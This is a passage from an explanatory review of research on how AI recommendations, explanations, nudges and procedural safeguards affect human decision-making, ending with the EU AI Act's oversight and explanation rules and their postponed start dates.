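Miller helped run that experiment. An independent test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, and offered a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The model would have classified 75% of the individuals in the test pool correctly.

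| Help given | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance ($p = 0.154$), partly because four decisions per person give a noisy measure. Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 opened all of it for every individual. When describing how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. They may have left part of the analysis to the system even though it made no recommendation.

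The two experiments may be compatible. Kornowicz's model was right more often, so people had less to gain from resisting it. Also, Le and colleagues showed the evidence automatically, whereas people in Kornowicz's experiment had to ask for it.

#### The same accuracy with different errors

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of errors people made. In their study, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but the amount of evidence people needed before saying yes did. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion $c$ from signal detection theory. A lower $c$ means people were readier to say the theme was present, whatever the AI had advised.

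An AI recommendation lowered $c$ by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people explored evidence without a recommendation, $c$ fell by 0.09, which was not significant. They also took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a recommendation alone.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and such a shift would be dangerous if saying yes meant accusing someone of a crime. But people without AI were already very reluctant to say yes ($c$ was about 1.16, where zero is neutral), so a lower threshold brought them closer to an even balance. The reported tests also compare each design with having no AI, so they don't establish that the design without a recommendation differed from the one with a bare recommendation.

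#### An explanation with the answer left out

A designer can also keep the explanation and drop the recommendation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* tested this by showing people pairs of meals and asking which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact was relevant to three questions. People received the AI's help only on the second, so their answers to the third showed whether they had learned the fact.

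The table gives the average improvement over the first question as a share of the possible improvement. For example, going from 50% right to 75% right would count as 0.5. Each row comes from a separate experiment with more than 200 people, and the last column shows how much people learned when they were told only whether their answer was right.

| AI help on the second question | Second question | Third question | Third question without AI help |
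|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved immediate decisions, but only seeing the explanation alone led people to learn significantly more than they did without AI. A second sample gave the same result. The explanation was a fact such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", so people had to work out which meal it favoured.

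In the house-price experiment, by contrast, people who saw evidence without the prediction often ignored it because they couldn't tell which price it supported. An explanation without a recommendation probably needs to include information about the task that makes sense on its own.

The AI in the nutrition experiments was always right, so the experiments can't show whether the design helps people reject an AI's mistakes. People with a high need for cognition learned more from the explanation alone than others did (0.39 compared with 0.26). A typical participant finished the study in six minutes, so it couldn't test whether the learning lasted.

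### Steering people towards an answer

Some researchers accept that any display influences people and try to use that influence. In behavioural science, a nudge steers people by changing the setting in which they choose, without removing options or significantly changing their incentives. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an explanation of an individual prediction resembles a familiar kind of nudge that gives people a small amount of relevant information as they decide.

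Franklin contrasts nudges with boosts, which give people skills they can use later. Franklin thinks counterfactual explanations and general descriptions of a model are closer to boosts, because they could teach people how the task works or when the system is likely to fail. To tell a boost from a nudge, Franklin suggests having doctors read X-rays with explanations, then testing them without AI two weeks later to see whether they have learned to do as well on their own.

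The estate agents' charts were general explanations, but they only partly fit the idea of a boost, because the agents seem to have learned about their own limits rather than prices.

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) describe an experiment with deliberately biased explanations. Participants traded shares with a million virtual yen over 45 simulated days. A program gave the chances that the price would rise, stay level or fall, with an explanation for each. A robot could stress any explanation by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes.

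A model trained on other people's trades predicted how the participant would react to each choice of emphasis. The program then chose the emphasis most likely to bring the participant's decision close to the one its own trading strategy would make. In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024), Fukuchi and Yamada used the same principle to choose which explanations to show.

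The program's strategy would have earned 90,000 yen, while buying as many shares as possible at the start and keeping them would have lost 32,500. Fukuchi and Yamada sorted the 51 participants into four groups after the experiment:

| Group | People | Behaviour | Rank by final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | Followed the strategy closely | 1 |
| Cautious | 10 | Traded little | 2 |
| Delayed | 14 | Followed the strategy but reacted late | 3 |
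| Contrarian | 11 | Often did the opposite, especially early on | 4 |

Fukuchi and Yamada take this variety as evidence that people kept their freedom of choice. But people would probably have traded differently from one another anyway. The analysis includes no group with unbiased explanations, so it can't show what the emphasis changed. The strategy also performed well, and Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge they still need to test whether people could escape a bad one.

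#### Does steering respect autonomy?

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to systems that nudge people along predetermined paths. It proposes AI that asks people questions, so that they continue to form their own judgements. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (2023) defends nudges on the grounds that they arguably preserve some freedom of choice, because they influence people without fully manipulating or coercing them. Some nudges also encourage slow thinking rather than exploit people's habits.

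That defence works better for a prompt to reflect than for a biased explanation. If the robot stresses only the reasons to buy, a trader can still sell, but has a distorted basis for deciding. If the strategy is wrong, the emphasis pushes the trader towards the mistake. Telling people that the system stresses some reasons to influence them would meet part of the objection, though it might weaken the effect.

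### Showing less, or showing it selectively

Designers can also use progressive disclosure, which means starting with a simple display and adding detail later or on request. Springer and Whittaker (2018) recommend this in *Progressive Disclosure*, after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative people's writing was. One version showed a single gauge, and the other also coloured each word by its score.

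In the first study, 100 people tried both versions. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours distracted them and undermined the simple rules they had formed about how the program worked. The second study suggested that people may benefit from starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors.

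That might suit a mood tracker, but it is risky for a decision aid. The E-meter's ratings were wrong by an average of about 16 points out of 100, so the coloured words could reveal real faults. A loan officer or doctor needs to know about such faults to judge how much to trust the tool. Details available on request may also go unread, as the fuller display often did in the vehicle experiments.

Another option is to give only a few selected reasons. *Selective Explanations* (2023) points out that people do this in conversation. For example, nobody explaining a fatal car accident lists all the dozens of events that may have led to it. Franklin cites research in which people found more detailed explanations less useful and less trustworthy. However, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that selective explanations did not suit everyone, and that people preferred them less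 in complex settings such as medicine. A system that selects the reasons can also hide bias by leaving out those that count against its advice.

#### Adapting support to the case or the person

A system can also vary how much help it gives. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2023) in which people always saw an explanation, but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. They thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice.

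The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a more drastic scheme. If the machine is highly confident and the person has performed worse than it in the past, the machine can decide without the person's input. In other cases it nudges them, for example by showing its answer immediately so that they anchor on it and are less likely to think slowly.

Results from the vehicle task give this some support, since letting the Recommender decide whenever it was highly confident would have raised accuracy slightly. But nobody could then have caught the remaining errors. The scheme also depends on the machine's confidence being accurate, and on past cases being a fair measure of the person's ability.

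### Safeguards in the procedure

Most of these designs still rely on one person to pay attention to each case. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* that this is a structural weakness, because people monitor a system less carefully the more reliable it is. They propose reserving certain steps for people and building the software so that it can't continue until a person has completed them.

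One example is the analysis of texts such as interview transcripts, in which researchers sort passages into categories. A person must first approve the concepts that the AI may use. One AI agent can then suggest categories, but a person decides whether to accept, change or reject them. People must then discuss the finished categories with colleagues or others who know the subject. A separate agent can apply the categories to the texts only once the software has a record of that discussion.

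The software logs who did what at each step, so an auditor can trace a decision without relying on the AI's account of its own reasoning. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested the design. It guarantees that a person acts at each step reserved for people, but a tired researcher could approve categories as carelessly as a loan officer accepts recommendations.

#### Second readers and audits

A hospital could have a second doctor review each case. If each doctor catches half of the AI's errors, and their misses are independent, together they will catch three-quarters. But if both read the same persuasive explanation, they may miss the same errors. Automation bias affects teams too, so it makes sense for the second doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice or the first doctor's answer.

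A second reader also adds false alarms. If each doctor independently rejects 5% of good advice by mistake, and either can block it, together they will block nearly 10%. The hospital then needs a way to settle disagreements.

Audits can reveal errors that individual users miss, provided they cover the recommendations users accepted as well as those they overrode. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff override 40 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. If auditors checked only the 85 overrides, they would find that just over half were mistakes, and a manager might conclude that staff should override the AI less. But the auditors would miss the 60 wrong recommendations that staff accepted. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would include six or seven of these on average.

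Afroogh and colleagues put more weight on checks by experts in the field, who would certify a system's performance after testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Users would then have a trustworthy figure for how often the advice is right. But a doctor couldn't tell from that average whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules on explanation and procedure for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the companies that supply these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions supplied with each system must cover its accuracy, its limitations and the arrangements for human oversight, among other things. The article does not require an explanation beside every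 recommendation.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

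When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. For most other systems, Lehle and Kaesmayr note that the law leaves the choice of mechanism to the organisations that provide or use them.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August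 2028, as ComplexDiscovery reports.

#### Explanations owed to the person affected

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It has exceptions, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

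The start date of this right is less clear. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to begin on the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part. A lender could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right has no practical effect before then.

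An explanation meant to help a loan officer decide should be judged by whether the officer decides better with it. An explanation for a refused applicant is meant to help them understand and contest the decision, which is a good reason to require it even if it never makes lending decisions more accurate.

If showing loan officers an AI's reasons before they decide makes them accept more bad advice, a lender could withhold the reasons at that stage and still give the applicant a faithful explanation afterwards.
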